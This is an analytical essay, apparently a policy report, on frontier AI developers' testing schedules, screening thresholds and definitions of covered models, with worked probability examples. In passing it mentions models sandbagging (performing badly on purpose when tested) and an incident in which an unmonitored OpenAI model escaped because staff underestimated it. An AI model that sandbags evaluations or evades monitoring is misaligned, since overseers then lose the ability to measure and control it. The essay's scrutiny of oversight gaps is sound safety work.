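Stein-Perlman was right about the text, though the researcher was probably right about what Anthropic intended. Stein-Perlman accepted that the company surely meant no more than six months. He said he was less worried that it would test too rarely than annoyed that he couldn't tell people exactly what it had promised. He also wanted a policy that would still work if a company with different intentions adopted it.

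Six months seemed fine to him for the models of 2024, but he was concerned about later models that are closer to being dangerous and improve faster. For those, he thought a company should test the final model before deployment rather than rely on having passed a test in the last six months. He recognised the drawback that a company has a reason to rush a test that is holding up a release.

Anthropic could have met most of these objections by setting a latest day to start each assessment and a latest day to finish it, with a short extension allowed if the company published its reasons. The three-day delay would then have been an ordinary extension, but a three-month delay would clearly have been a breach.

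### Reports every three to six months

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months rather than with each new model. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, having promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

A regular report has some advantages, since it can describe all of a company's models and safeguards together and falls due even if the company releases nothing. Williams and Freund particularly welcomed the inclusion of internal models, because a model can be dangerous before the public has access to it, and they knew of no other frontier company that reported on them in such a structured way. But they noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself.

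At first, a Risk Report had to cover every model that was public on the day the report came out. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report must cover the models that were public on that date, and it may mention later ones without treating them fully. Anthropic said it wanted the reports to be more thorough than system cards, and that this would be easier if staff didn't have to work in last-minute changes.

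The drawback is that a report can leave out a model released shortly before publication. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 30 September with a coverage date of 31 August. A model released on 1 September doesn't have to be in it. The next report may come as late as 30 March, 210 days after the model's release.

Some information about the model would be available in the meantime. Anthropic publishes system cards with its releases, and it must still produce the separate analysis for any public model it judges "significantly more capable". The long wait is for the fuller discussion, which considers the model alongside the company's other models and safeguards and explains why the benefits justify the risks.

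All of these are mainly duties to publish. Testing comes in indirectly: each Risk Report must include evaluations of the models it covers, and Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case that they are dangerous. But the policy sets no date for the tests themselves. A report published in August could rest on tests from May. The company can also analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. Under the 2024 policy, six months of accumulated improvements meant that a full assessment was due. Under the current one, the passing of six months means that a document is due, and the company decides how much fresh testing the document needs. (California separately requires quarterly summaries of some risk assessments.)

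### When the company's own finding starts the clock

Some AI models are never released to the public, or are released only after staff have used them for months. For these models, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis, starting when Anthropic itself determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks. This deadline applies to risks from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and from automated research.

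Here is how that could work for an invented model:

| Date | Event | Days since first use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Staff begin using the model | 0 |
| 20 April | Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks | 41 |
| 20 May | The analysis is due | 71 |

The 30-day limit applies only to the second part of this period. The first part, which lasts 41 days here, has no limit. If the company made its determination on 20 June instead, the analysis would be due on 20 July, 132 days after first use, and the company would still be within the limit. If it never made a determination, the analysis would never be due.

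The regular Risk Report might also miss the model. A report has to include an internal model only if the company has made a similar determination by the time of publication, or if the model is used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The autonomous research condition is a helpful minimum because it depends on how staff use the model as well as on what they think of it.

In February, Anthropic applied the 30-day limit to any internal model that belonged in a Risk Report, including those doing large-scale autonomous research. The current wording sets a separate test for the 30-day limit and doesn't explicitly include those models. A model could therefore be doing fully autonomous research, and be certain to appear in the next Risk Report, without clearly being subject to the 30-day limit.

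There is a decent argument for starting the clock from a determination. A company can't publish an analysis of a danger it hasn't noticed, and it often needs weeks of use and testing to notice one. Developers also produce many internal versions of a model, most of them unremarkable. A 30-day limit from first use would require developers to keep producing documents about versions that staff had already abandoned.

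Those are reasons to allow time for the determination, but not unlimited time. A company could give itself, say, 14 days from first substantial use to decide whether a model needs an analysis, and record the date and the answer. The deadline would ensure that the company decides, though its answer could still be wrong. In the example, it would have to decide by 24 March and publish by 23 April, 44 days after first use.

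The current outside check on procedure may not help much with this. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could compare the determination on 20 April with the publication on 20 May and find that the company followed its procedures. Whether the company should have reached its conclusion in March is a question of substance, and the policy says that the review will not focus on substantive outcomes. A later Risk Report should help more, because in it the company must look back at its decisions to use such models internally between reports and discuss whether they still seem reasonable.

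### How the intervals compare with the pace of 2026

Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By August it had Claude Mythos 5 and a stronger, unreleased model, and on 9 November it published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. That is at least two further models in nine months, an average of at least one every four and a half months. A model that just missed a coverage date could go up to seven months without full coverage in a Risk Report, and Anthropic might well have replaced it by then.

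The 71 days in the example are also long by this standard. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's illustration of ordinary progress, it grows about 1.5x in 71 days, or about 2.4x at double that pace. By the time the analysis comes out, staff could be using a noticeably better model than the one it describes.

Fixed intervals don't adjust to this. A six-month limit allows 3x growth in an ordinary year of that kind and 9x in a year when the pace doubles, which is when people outside the company would most want recent information. The policy allows Anthropic to report every three months, which would reduce the 9x to 3x, but doesn't require it to do so when progress speeds up.

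## Screening tests that decide whether a full assessment is run

A full assessment can take a month and occupy outside specialists, so several developers first run a quicker, less demanding screening test to decide whether a model needs one. If the model stays below the test's cut-off, the company can release it without looking much further for dangerous capabilities. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore strongly influences how many full assessments take place.

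### Two stages at four companies

Under its 2024–26 policy, Anthropic used a preliminary assessment to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model that met either the 4x or the six-month condition counted as notably more capable, and Anthropic had to assess it comprehensively. Otherwise, Anthropic wrote, "no further testing is necessary", although the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a comprehensive assessment.

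The burden of proof changed between the two stages. In a comprehensive assessment, staff had to map the most likely threats, find strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and forecast how much better it might do by the next round. If they couldn't show that the model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. But if a model fell short of "notably more capable", staff didn't have to show anything about weapons or write a Capability Report for the chief executive and the board.

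OpenAI's automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations, measure proxies for danger. For biological weapons, experts have written tests on five stages of making and using a weapon, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. Each test has a warning score, called an "indicative threshold", but the framework doesn't give the scores. The slower second stage of assessment is a Deep Dive, which can include laboratory studies, tests by outside organisations, or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

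If a model scores high, the Safety Advisory Group may skip the Deep Dive, accept as a precaution that the model has crossed the capability threshold, and recommend safeguards. If all the scores are low, the group may stop there or ask for a Deep Dive to get more evidence. It keeps this discretion even when automated results suggest that a model has, or is close to, Critical capabilities.

Under the February 2026 version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (unrelated to OpenAI's legal compliance document of the same title), Microsoft runs its most advanced models through benchmarks for six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. It calls this a leading-indicator assessment because it regards these abilities as precursors of dangerous ones. Staff repeat the assessment at several points in training, again before deployment, and at least every six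 months. Any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" must then have a deeper, direct assessment of dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks.

The second stage is therefore compulsory at Microsoft, but the company no longer defines "frontier capabilities", the phrase that triggers it. The first version, from February 2025, defined them as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. "Significant" was vague, but an employee could at least have compared a set of scores with the definition. The change log for 2026 doesn't mention that the definition was removed. Microsoft also stopped promising to repeat the deeper assessment every six months and now repeats it only after material changes to a deployed model's risk profile. It says this matches "emerging industry standards".

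The old definition also had a problem, because it compared a model with the best existing models. If a rival had released a model that could help someone build a weapon, then on a literal reading Microsoft could have matched it without having to run a deeper assessment.

Google DeepMind runs the full assessment on a new model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It uses screening only for later versions. After a post-training run, staff look at the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and they may run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. Google DeepMind requires another full assessment only if both the model has materially improved and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The framework sets no numerical threshold for either condition.

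In the full assessment, the company uses alert thresholds, which it sets slightly below the dangerous level. When a model reaches one, the company must analyse how close the model is to the dangerous level and write a response plan. Most plans involve safeguards. But if the company decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from dangerous, the plan may include updating the alert threshold.

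According to *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about the company's tests, the tests imitate real threats but are "definitely not at the threshold" where radical action would be justified. An alarm from such a test may well be false. Still, the company can change the score that triggers an alarm after seeing the result, and it makes no promise in its framework to tell the public when it does.

| Company | Cut-off for the second stage | Does the framework give a figure? | Must a result above it lead to the second stage? | Who can order it anyway? |
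|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024–26 | "Notably more capable" | Yes: 4x or six months | Yes | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Indicative thresholds | No | No | Safety Advisory Group |
| Microsoft, 2026 | "Frontier capabilities" | No | Yes | Nobody named |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Material improvement that could undermine the case for acceptable risk | No | Yes | Nobody named |

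Each of the four companies sets its own cut-off, and the only numerical one is no longer in force. None names a public benchmark and a score that would trigger a full assessment. Microsoft comes closest because it screens on general benchmarks, but it doesn't name the benchmarks or the scores.

### How the errors combine

Suppose that a screening test catches 80% of dangerous models, and that a full assessment would catch 90% of them if the company ran it on every one. Out of 1,000 dangerous models, screening passes on 800. If the errors of the two stages are independent, the full assessment catches 90% of those, or 720:

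0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

Together, the screening test and the full assessment miss 280 dangerous models, 200 of which never reach the full assessment. Even with a perfect full assessment, the two stages would catch only 80% of dangerous models. A company that wants to miss fewer should probably improve the screening test first, even though the full assessment gets most of the money and attention.

The two stages' errors are unlikely to be independent. Google DeepMind's lighter tests come from the same family as its full ones, so both may miss the same route to a weapon. A model could also do badly on purpose when it recognises a test, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. A model that does this at the first stage would presumably do it at the second.

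The two stages together catch a larger share of models when their errors overlap. If the 100 models that the full assessment would miss are all among the 200 that screening misses, the full assessment catches all 800 that it receives, for a total of 80%. If the two stages miss entirely different models, the total falls to 70%.

Overlapping errors do harm when the company uses the full assessment to check its screening test. Suppose it runs both tests on all 1,000 models, takes the 900 that the full assessment catches, and counts how many of those the screening test also catches. If the errors are independent, the count is 720, or 80%, which is the screening test's true catch rate. If the errors overlap completely, the count is 800, or 89%. This overstates the catch rate because the comparison leaves out the models that both tests miss.

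Repeating a screening test helps less when its errors have the same cause each time. Suppose a dangerous ability is present in three successive versions of a model, and the test has a 20% chance of missing it in each. If the errors are independent, the test misses all three only 0.8% of the time. If it misses the first because of a gap in its questions, it will miss the other two for the same reason, so the chance of missing all three stays at 20%. A long record of negative results can therefore be much weaker evidence that the ability is absent than it seems.

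Using a different kind of test at the second stage reduces the overlap. A trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help can reveal things that no set of automated questions covers. But this only helps with models that reach the second stage. A company that never fully assesses models below the cut-off can't find out how many dangerous ones it has let through. OpenAI plans periodic Deep Dives to validate its automated tests, which could reveal such models if some Deep Dives covered low scorers. The framework doesn't specify how often Deep Dives happen or how OpenAI picks the models.

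### What an average can hide

The more tests a company averages, the less a jump in one field changes the average. Suppose it averages twenty. A new model scores 50% on nineteen of them, as the old one did, but on the twentieth, which covers laboratory methods for handling viruses, the score rises from 20% to 80%. The average rises from 48.5% to 51.5%, which most people would call an incremental improvement and which would be easy to mistake for noise.

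Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) recognises that such jumps are possible, listing among the limitations of its argument about misaligned models that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get bigger. Microsoft's 2025 definition addressed this by counting a significant jump in a single ability, but those abilities were broad, such as scientific and mathematical reasoning, so a jump in virology alone could still have been missed.

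Testing each field separately makes a false alarm more likely. If each of twenty tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A company that ordered a full assessment after every alarm would order one for most of its models, so the screening would save little work. The sensible fix is to repeat the test that raised the alarm, with new questions, before calling in the experts. This would perhaps take days, and a real jump in capability should show up again.

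### Claude Opus 4.1

The best-documented use of a screening result to avoid a full assessment came in August 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an upgrade to Claude Opus 4, which it had described in a system card that May. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) stated that the new model was not "notably more capable" than the old one and that new evaluations under the company's policy were "therefore not required".

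Anthropic did not give an effective compute figure with this conclusion. Less than six months had passed, so the calendar condition could hardly have applied. The compute condition may also have been unlikely to apply if Anthropic made Opus 4.1 mainly through more post-training, which its compute measure excluded.

The company tested the model anyway, using only automated tests. It ran no trials with human participants, no expert red-teaming and no new pre-release tests with its government partners, and it left out one of its two suites of AI research tasks and its survey of how staff use the model. These are some of the results:

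| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software engineering problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Creative biology | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Virology, first long task | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Virology, second long task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 2.99x | 2.84x |
| Reinforcement learning on a text-based task | 0.625 | 0.425 |

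Overall, the scores support Anthropic's description of the model as an incremental improvement. Several scores fell, and the speed-up remained below the 4x that Anthropic associates with an expert. A full assessment three months after the last one would probably have reached the same conclusion.

But the scores in the creative biology row each have an uncertainty of 0.09, so the test could not reliably have detected a rise from 0.47 to 0.55. It shows little more than that the model hadn't made a huge leap. In the software engineering row, the level of concern was half of the 42 problems, or 21. Opus 4 was 4.4 problems short of that level and Opus 4.1 was 2.6 short, so one "incremental" update had covered about 40% of the distance, and two more of the same size would have passed it.

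The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, took the result to mean that the whole system card and testing process had been optional. That's nearly right, but Anthropic still had to do enough of a preliminary assessment to know that the model fell below the standard. Beyond that, it could have published nothing and run no biology tests. The company deserves some credit for doing more than it had to. But it also chose which tests to run, and all of them were cheap and automated. They might well have missed a large improvement in, say, the model's ability to coach a novice through an experiment.

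### A screening result that led to more testing

By contrast, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported on 18 August 2026 "preliminary evidence" that its Astra model might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold because, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

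This is how two-stage testing should work. The early result was uncertain, so OpenAI investigated further and accepted a finding that brought extra duties. Such duties can be burdensome. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The case shows that OpenAI will follow up a strong warning sign in a model it already suspects, but it can't show how OpenAI treats a weak one, because the company has no reason to announce that a model fell just below an indicative threshold.

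### When models pass the tests

An automated test can rule out a danger only while models fail it, because a model that can't solve the easy version of a problem almost certainly can't solve the real one. Once models get nearly everything right, the test is saturated. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the real task is harder, but the test no longer gives any reason to think that the model is safe.

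By August 2025, Anthropic was already giving low priority to saturated tests because they could not provide useful information. Opus 4.1, like Opus 4, had saturated two of the five criteria in a test of whether a model could get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' checks. Its scores on four of six short computational biology tasks were low enough to rule out concern, which means that the other two tasks could no longer rule it out.

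Dropping saturated tests is reasonable, but it affects how the remaining results should be read. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 stayed below critical thresholds in all the autonomy tests that had not saturated. This is partly a result of how the tests were selected. If a company removes each test once models pass it, its models will look safely below the threshold on the remaining tests until there are none left. A fairer summary would also include the number of tests the company has retired and what each was meant to rule out.

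Microsoft admits a benchmark to its screening suite only if the best models typically score below 70%. This rule keeps the suite informative, but it means replacing benchmarks regularly, and a score on a new benchmark can't be compared with an old model's score on a retired one. To compare the models, Microsoft would have to run the old one on the new benchmark, which is fairly easy, but the framework doesn't require it.

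Anthropic no longer has a formal screening stage, but the comparisons with earlier models in its 2026 system cards still serve some of the same purpose. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded from its evaluations that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Some of the cybersecurity benchmarks in those evaluations had not appeared in a system card before.

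The September cards show how one comparison can rest on another. On 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic placed that model below the same threshold, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1.

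The second reason is direct evidence about Opus 5.5, but the first depends on Anthropic's earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1, which the company itself has said is uncertain. If that judgement was wrong, Anthropic is probably also wrong about Opus 5.5 and about any later model it clears by comparison with either.

For AI research, Anthropic relied partly on whether its own development work had sped up, a measure that can't saturate because it has no maximum score. It found no sustained doubling in pace that it could attribute to AI. Google DeepMind also allows itself to use information about its own pace of research in this way. But the acceleration has to happen before anyone can measure it, whereas a screening test should give a warning in advance.

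### The case for screening

Companies have good reasons to screen models. Microsoft builds and uses a wide range of them, many designed to be fast and cheap, and running weapons trials on all of them would be wasteful. OpenAI needs tests that can keep up with its faster releases. Few people can judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work, and testing harmless models leaves them less time for worrying ones.

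Some invented numbers show how much work screening can save. Suppose a company makes 100 models, five of them dangerous. The screening test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The full assessment catches 90% of the dangerous models it is run on, and the two tests' errors are independent.

| Approach | Full assessments | Dangerous models caught, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
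| No screening | 100 | 4.5 |
| Screening as above | About 14 | 3.6 |
| A lower cut-off, which catches 95% with 30% false alarms | About 33 | 4.3 |

Screening saves 86 full assessments and lets through roughly one more dangerous model. Lowering the cut-off avoids most of that loss and still saves two thirds of the work. The defence of screening is therefore sound, but it supports a cautious cut-off, not a high one or one that the company keeps secret.

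The company could also give full assessments to a few of the models it has screened out, to look for dangerous ones that the screening test missed. In the second row of the table, about 86 models fall below the cut-off and one of them is dangerous, so a random sample of ten has about a 12% chance of including it. The chance would probably be higher if the company picked the ten models that came closest to the cut-off, or the ten that improved most in a single field.

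## What counts as a new frontier model

A developer's framework requires testing, even a screening test, only for the models it covers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as a common element of company policies, but a testing schedule doesn't apply to models that the company has left out. Most frameworks cover "frontier" models, loosely the most capable models of the day. The term has at least four more exact definitions, and a model can count as frontier under one but not another.

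### Four definitions and three awkward models

Under a definition based on training compute, a model counts if its training used more than a fixed number of operations. The developer knows how much compute it used before it runs any tests, so there is little room for dispute about whether a model counts. OpenAI bases the scope of its legal compliance document on laws that use compute thresholds, but notes that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

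A developer can also compare a new model with its own earlier ones, as Anthropic does now and did under its 4x trigger. It can instead compare the model with the best that anyone has built. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul accepted a definition of this kind, in which frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Of the four definitions, only the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers directly to danger. It depends on whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold.

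Some hypothetical models show where the definitions differ. Suppose a developer's best model last year used 100 units of compute, and its framework covers any model that uses more. The developer has since built three models. One is a general model that matches last year's best with 36 units. Another is a specialist model trained only on biological data with 5 units. The third used 80 units and is worse than last year's best at almost everything but much better at breaking into computers.

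| Definition | Cheap model that matches last year's best | Biology specialist | Weaker overall, better at hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 units of compute | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Clearly better than the developer's earlier models | Not covered | Covered only if the developer compares biology separately | Covered only if the developer compares hacking separately |
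| Matches the best general models anywhere | Not covered, if others have moved on | Not covered | Not covered |
| Plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Depends how close last year's best was | Covered, if the developer suspects the danger | Covered, if the developer suspects the danger |

The compute threshold misses all three, and it will miss more models every year. In 2024, Anthropic informally estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8 each year. At that rate, a developer can match last year's best model with 36% of the compute, and the best model of two years ago with 13%. If last year's best model needed safeguards, a new model that matches it with less compute probably needs them too, but the threshold would leave it out.

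Another problem with comparing a model to the best anywhere is that the frontier moves while the dangerous level of ability stays fixed. If that level is 100 on some scale, and the world's best model scores 90 this year and 150 next year, a model that scores 110 would be far ahead this year and unremarkable next year, but dangerous in both. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses a fixed baseline instead, measuring a model's help against the tools of 2021.

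An unprotected model at 110 could be the most dangerous one available if the model at 150 has strong safeguards. The usual reply is that the weaker model adds little danger once the stronger one is on sale, which is true if the same people can use the stronger model and its safeguards are no better.

Comparing a model with the developer's earlier models works well for a company that improves its models steadily and has assessed the old ones properly, but a new developer has no earlier models to compare against. This method also tends to miss models with uneven abilities, unless the developer compares each area of dangerous capability separately.

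A plausible chance of danger is the best definition in theory, since it could cover every model in the table, but it applies only if the developer suspects a danger. A company could address this by covering any model that meets at least one of the four definitions, so that a model from a large training run would count even if nobody expected it to be dangerous. This would require more assessments, though low-effort screening would limit the extra work.

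### OpenAI's scope clause

OpenAI's clause has a general rule, the "plausible chance" test, and some examples. OpenAI makes an exception to the rule when an existing Safeguards Report, its document on the protections for a deployment, already addresses the risks.

OpenAI's examples include frontier models planned for release, unexpectedly strong updates, and agentic systems (which carry out tasks in many steps by themselves) that substantially advance the frontier. These systems can include important agents that only staff use. OpenAI also includes major changes to how it offers an existing model, such as releasing the weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

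OpenAI names two frontier models in the clause, its reasoning models o1 and o3, but doesn't define the term, so whether another model counts is a matter of judgement. But the list contains only examples, so a model can be covered without being on it. The biology specialist would fall under the general rule if OpenAI thought the model had a plausible chance of helping novices make a known biological weapon.

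OpenAI also gives no figure for "plausible". Suppose staff think a model has a 5% chance of having reached a threshold, and decide this is too low to count. That may be reasonable for one model, but if they do the same for ten models, and the chances are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one has reached the threshold without a required assessment.

The exception for risks that a Safeguards Report already addresses is meant to let OpenAI reuse the protections it has built for models at the High threshold instead of starting again for each similar model. But OpenAI requires its automated tests only for covered models. Read literally, the exception could exempt a smaller model from those tests even if OpenAI fully expected it to reach High, as long as the existing protections addressed the risk and the model could not reach Critical. Whether the protections address the risk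 depends partly on the new model, which might be easier to trick into answering dangerous questions than the model OpenAI designed them for. OpenAI would have to test the new model to find out.

The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision in doubtful cases, which gives it more power over scope than over safeguards, where OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. But a case reaches the group only if somebody notices that it is doubtful. Employees can help because OpenAI lets them raise concerns about possible violations and ask for a summary of test results and of the group's recommendations, though there may be no results to summarise if nobody tested the model.

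### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and promoted it as a clear improvement on GPT-4o, especially at coding. The company did not publish a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not publish one, because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, responded that system cards are AI companies' main way of reporting the safety tests they have run, and that publishing them is voluntary. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that the improvements made a report more important, since a more capable model can do more harm.

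OpenAI gave a fuller reply in May, when it added the model to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems work, wrote that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3. The company also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results that included GPT-4.1. The tests covered areas such as harmful content, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules) and invented facts. These tests do not assess whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

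OpenAI was probably right on the substance. In version 2 of its framework, dated the day after the release, it stated that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe biological or cybersecurity risks. The released model was weaker than those, so it was unlikely to be an exception. But OpenAI added that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would soon be able to create such risks. OpenAI may also have run the tests, but without a card, outsiders couldn't see them.

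The weaker part of OpenAI's defence is the word "frontier", which it had been using loosely. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release and named six earlier releases as examples, including GPT-4.5 and o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model. Less than two months earlier, in the first version of GPT-4.5's system card, OpenAI had described GPT-4.5 as its largest language model but not a frontier model. It soon removed that sentence.

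GPT-4.5 was a frontier model by compute, but not by comparison with OpenAI's best reasoning models. OpenAI made the cautious choice and published a system card for it. For GPT-4.1, it cited a similar comparison as a reason not to publish one. Both decisions might be defensible, but nobody could have predicted them from the company's promise.

### What the 2026 rewrite has changed so far

OpenAI has not yet published its rewritten framework, so the scope clause has not changed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by the time OpenAI announced the rewrite in August, it had strengthened monitoring, introduced safeguards earlier in development, and devoted more computing power to studying how its models reason and act.

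OpenAI requires the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is "of Sol capability or higher". Sol is GPT-5.6-Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed at High for cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't explain how it makes this comparison for a model that is weaker than Sol overall but better at hacking.

OpenAI's security rules deal better with a model that specializes in hacking, even if it scores poorly on everything else. The strictest rules would cover it because they apply to work involving Astra or models built for cybersecurity, and to all other cyber-related work.

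OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges the company's safeguards by stage, from research to staff use to public release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. Such a review could apply without anyone first calling the model a frontier model, but its thoroughness may still depend on what staff expect to find.

OpenAI has also suggested a shared measure for the whole industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a post by the company and its leaders, developers would use perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached an agreed threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it follows directly from the loss:

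perplexity = e^loss

In the earlier example, a fall in loss from 2.00 to 1.87 lowers perplexity from about 7.4 to 6.5. Perplexity is easy to measure and doesn't require a judgment about danger. But like a loss-based measure of effective compute, it can miss most of what a model gains after pretraining, and a model specialized in biology could predict ordinary text very badly. The other tests would have to cover these cases. OpenAI has not specified the exact threshold.

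### "Significantly more capable"

Anthropic must produce an extra risk analysis, outside its regular cycle of Risk Reports, when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The rule doesn't rely on the word "frontier", and Anthropic doesn't define "significantly". The analysis covers, for example, how the new model's capabilities and tendencies change the earlier conclusions.

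The word "all" matters because a new model is compared with the strongest model already analysed, even if the public can't use that model. Suppose Anthropic's best public model scores 100 on some scale, and it has analysed an internal model that scores 150. If it then releases a model that scores 140, the public gets a large jump in capability, but Anthropic owes no extra analysis because the new model is weaker than the internal one. This could happen, since Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discussed a model that was stronger than Claude Mythos 5 and not yet released.

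This makes some sense, because if Anthropic has shown that a stronger model poses little risk, a weaker one will often pose little risk too. But an argument that a model is safe when monitored employees use it may not hold for millions of members of the public, some of whom will try to misuse it. Anthropic would at least publish a system card with the release, and would have to cover the model in its next regular Risk Report if the model was still on sale.

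The word "or" causes a similar problem. A model counts as already analysed if Anthropic has publicly analysed its risks from chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, *or* automated research. On a literal reading, an analysis of any one of these risks is enough. An internal model that Anthropic had analysed only for misalignment would then raise the threshold for counting a public model as a new frontier model, even if the public model's main danger was biological. Anthropic probably didn't intend this, and could fix it by comparing models separately for each risk.

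For internal models, Anthropic compares risks instead of capabilities. This works better for a model that is no more capable than the last one but more likely to deceive people. A public model with the same fault would not clearly require an extra analysis.

Anthropic last revised these rules in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026. In the changelog, it says only that the update "refines our approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models". It doesn't give the old wording or explain whether the new rules require more analyses or fewer, although it promises in the same policy to record the differences between versions. The separate test for internal models, which replaced February's broader 30-day rule, probably dates from this update, because no other changelog entry since February mentions off-cycle analyses. If so, the update Anthropic describes as a refinement left fewer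 internal models subject to the deadline.

### Judging a model before testing it

All of these definitions except the compute threshold require a developer to estimate a model's capability to decide whether it must assess that capability. This is circular but not always harmful, since people often make a rough guess to decide whether a careful measurement is worthwhile. It does harm when a developer wrongly believes a model is weak and therefore doesn't gather the evidence that would correct that belief.

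The Hugging Face incident is the clearest parallel from 2026. Before it, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and on staff use of frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools. OpenAI used its own estimate of risk to decide what to monitor, and it left the model that escaped unmonitored because, as Constantin reported, it had underestimated that model.

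Staff can decide whether a new model needs a full assessment without already having a view on how dangerous it is, if they use quick tests whose results would be different for a dangerous model. If a model fails the easy steps of a dangerous task despite good tools and many attempts, that is good evidence that it can't complete the task. A smaller copy of a fully assessed model is also unlikely to be more dangerous than its parent if it does worse on every relevant skill. Staff can reach a sound conclusion in a few days in both cases.

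How much a clear result is worth depends on the test. Take one of the models with a 5% chance of having reached a threshold. If a screening test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, a clear result lowers the chance that this model is dangerous to:

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 1.2%

If the developer instead uses a general benchmark that catches only 20% of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, a clear result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to 4.5%. If ten such models all get clear results, the chance that at least one is dangerous falls from 40% to 11% with the better test, but only to 37% with the general benchmark.

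General benchmarks are least informative about models whose dangerous skills are out of line with their other abilities, such as a model specialized in biology or one that is good at hacking but uneven overall. Comparison with an older model is also weak evidence when the developer has changed its training methods, since the new methods may have improved skills that nobody thought to check.

Early test results and expert assessments led OpenAI to conclude on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, although it had placed its previous models only at High. It added safeguards without waiting for proof. OpenAI writes in its legal compliance document that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

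OpenAI could also apply that standard when deciding which models the framework covers. At present, the framework covers a model if someone sees a plausible chance of danger. Under the stricter rule, it would cover every new model unless staff had evidence that ruled the danger out. For most small models, a few lines and some automated tests would be enough. OpenAI could then publish a list of the models it had left out, with the reason for each. For GPT-4.1, the reason might have fit in a short paragraph, if OpenAI had test scores showing that the model was weaker in each dangerous field than a model it had already assessed and placed below the High threshold.

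## Updates, derivative models and product changes

Developers usually keep changing a model after assessing it. They may train it a little further, make versions that are cheaper to run or connect it to new tools, and customers may adapt it to their own work. A derivative model is made from an existing model by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or a similar change. Other changes alter only the product around the model. Either kind of change can make an earlier capability assessment out of date, but most are minor, and developers usually exempt minor changes from a new full assessment.

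### What can change after an assessment

| Change | What happens | Likely effect on dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
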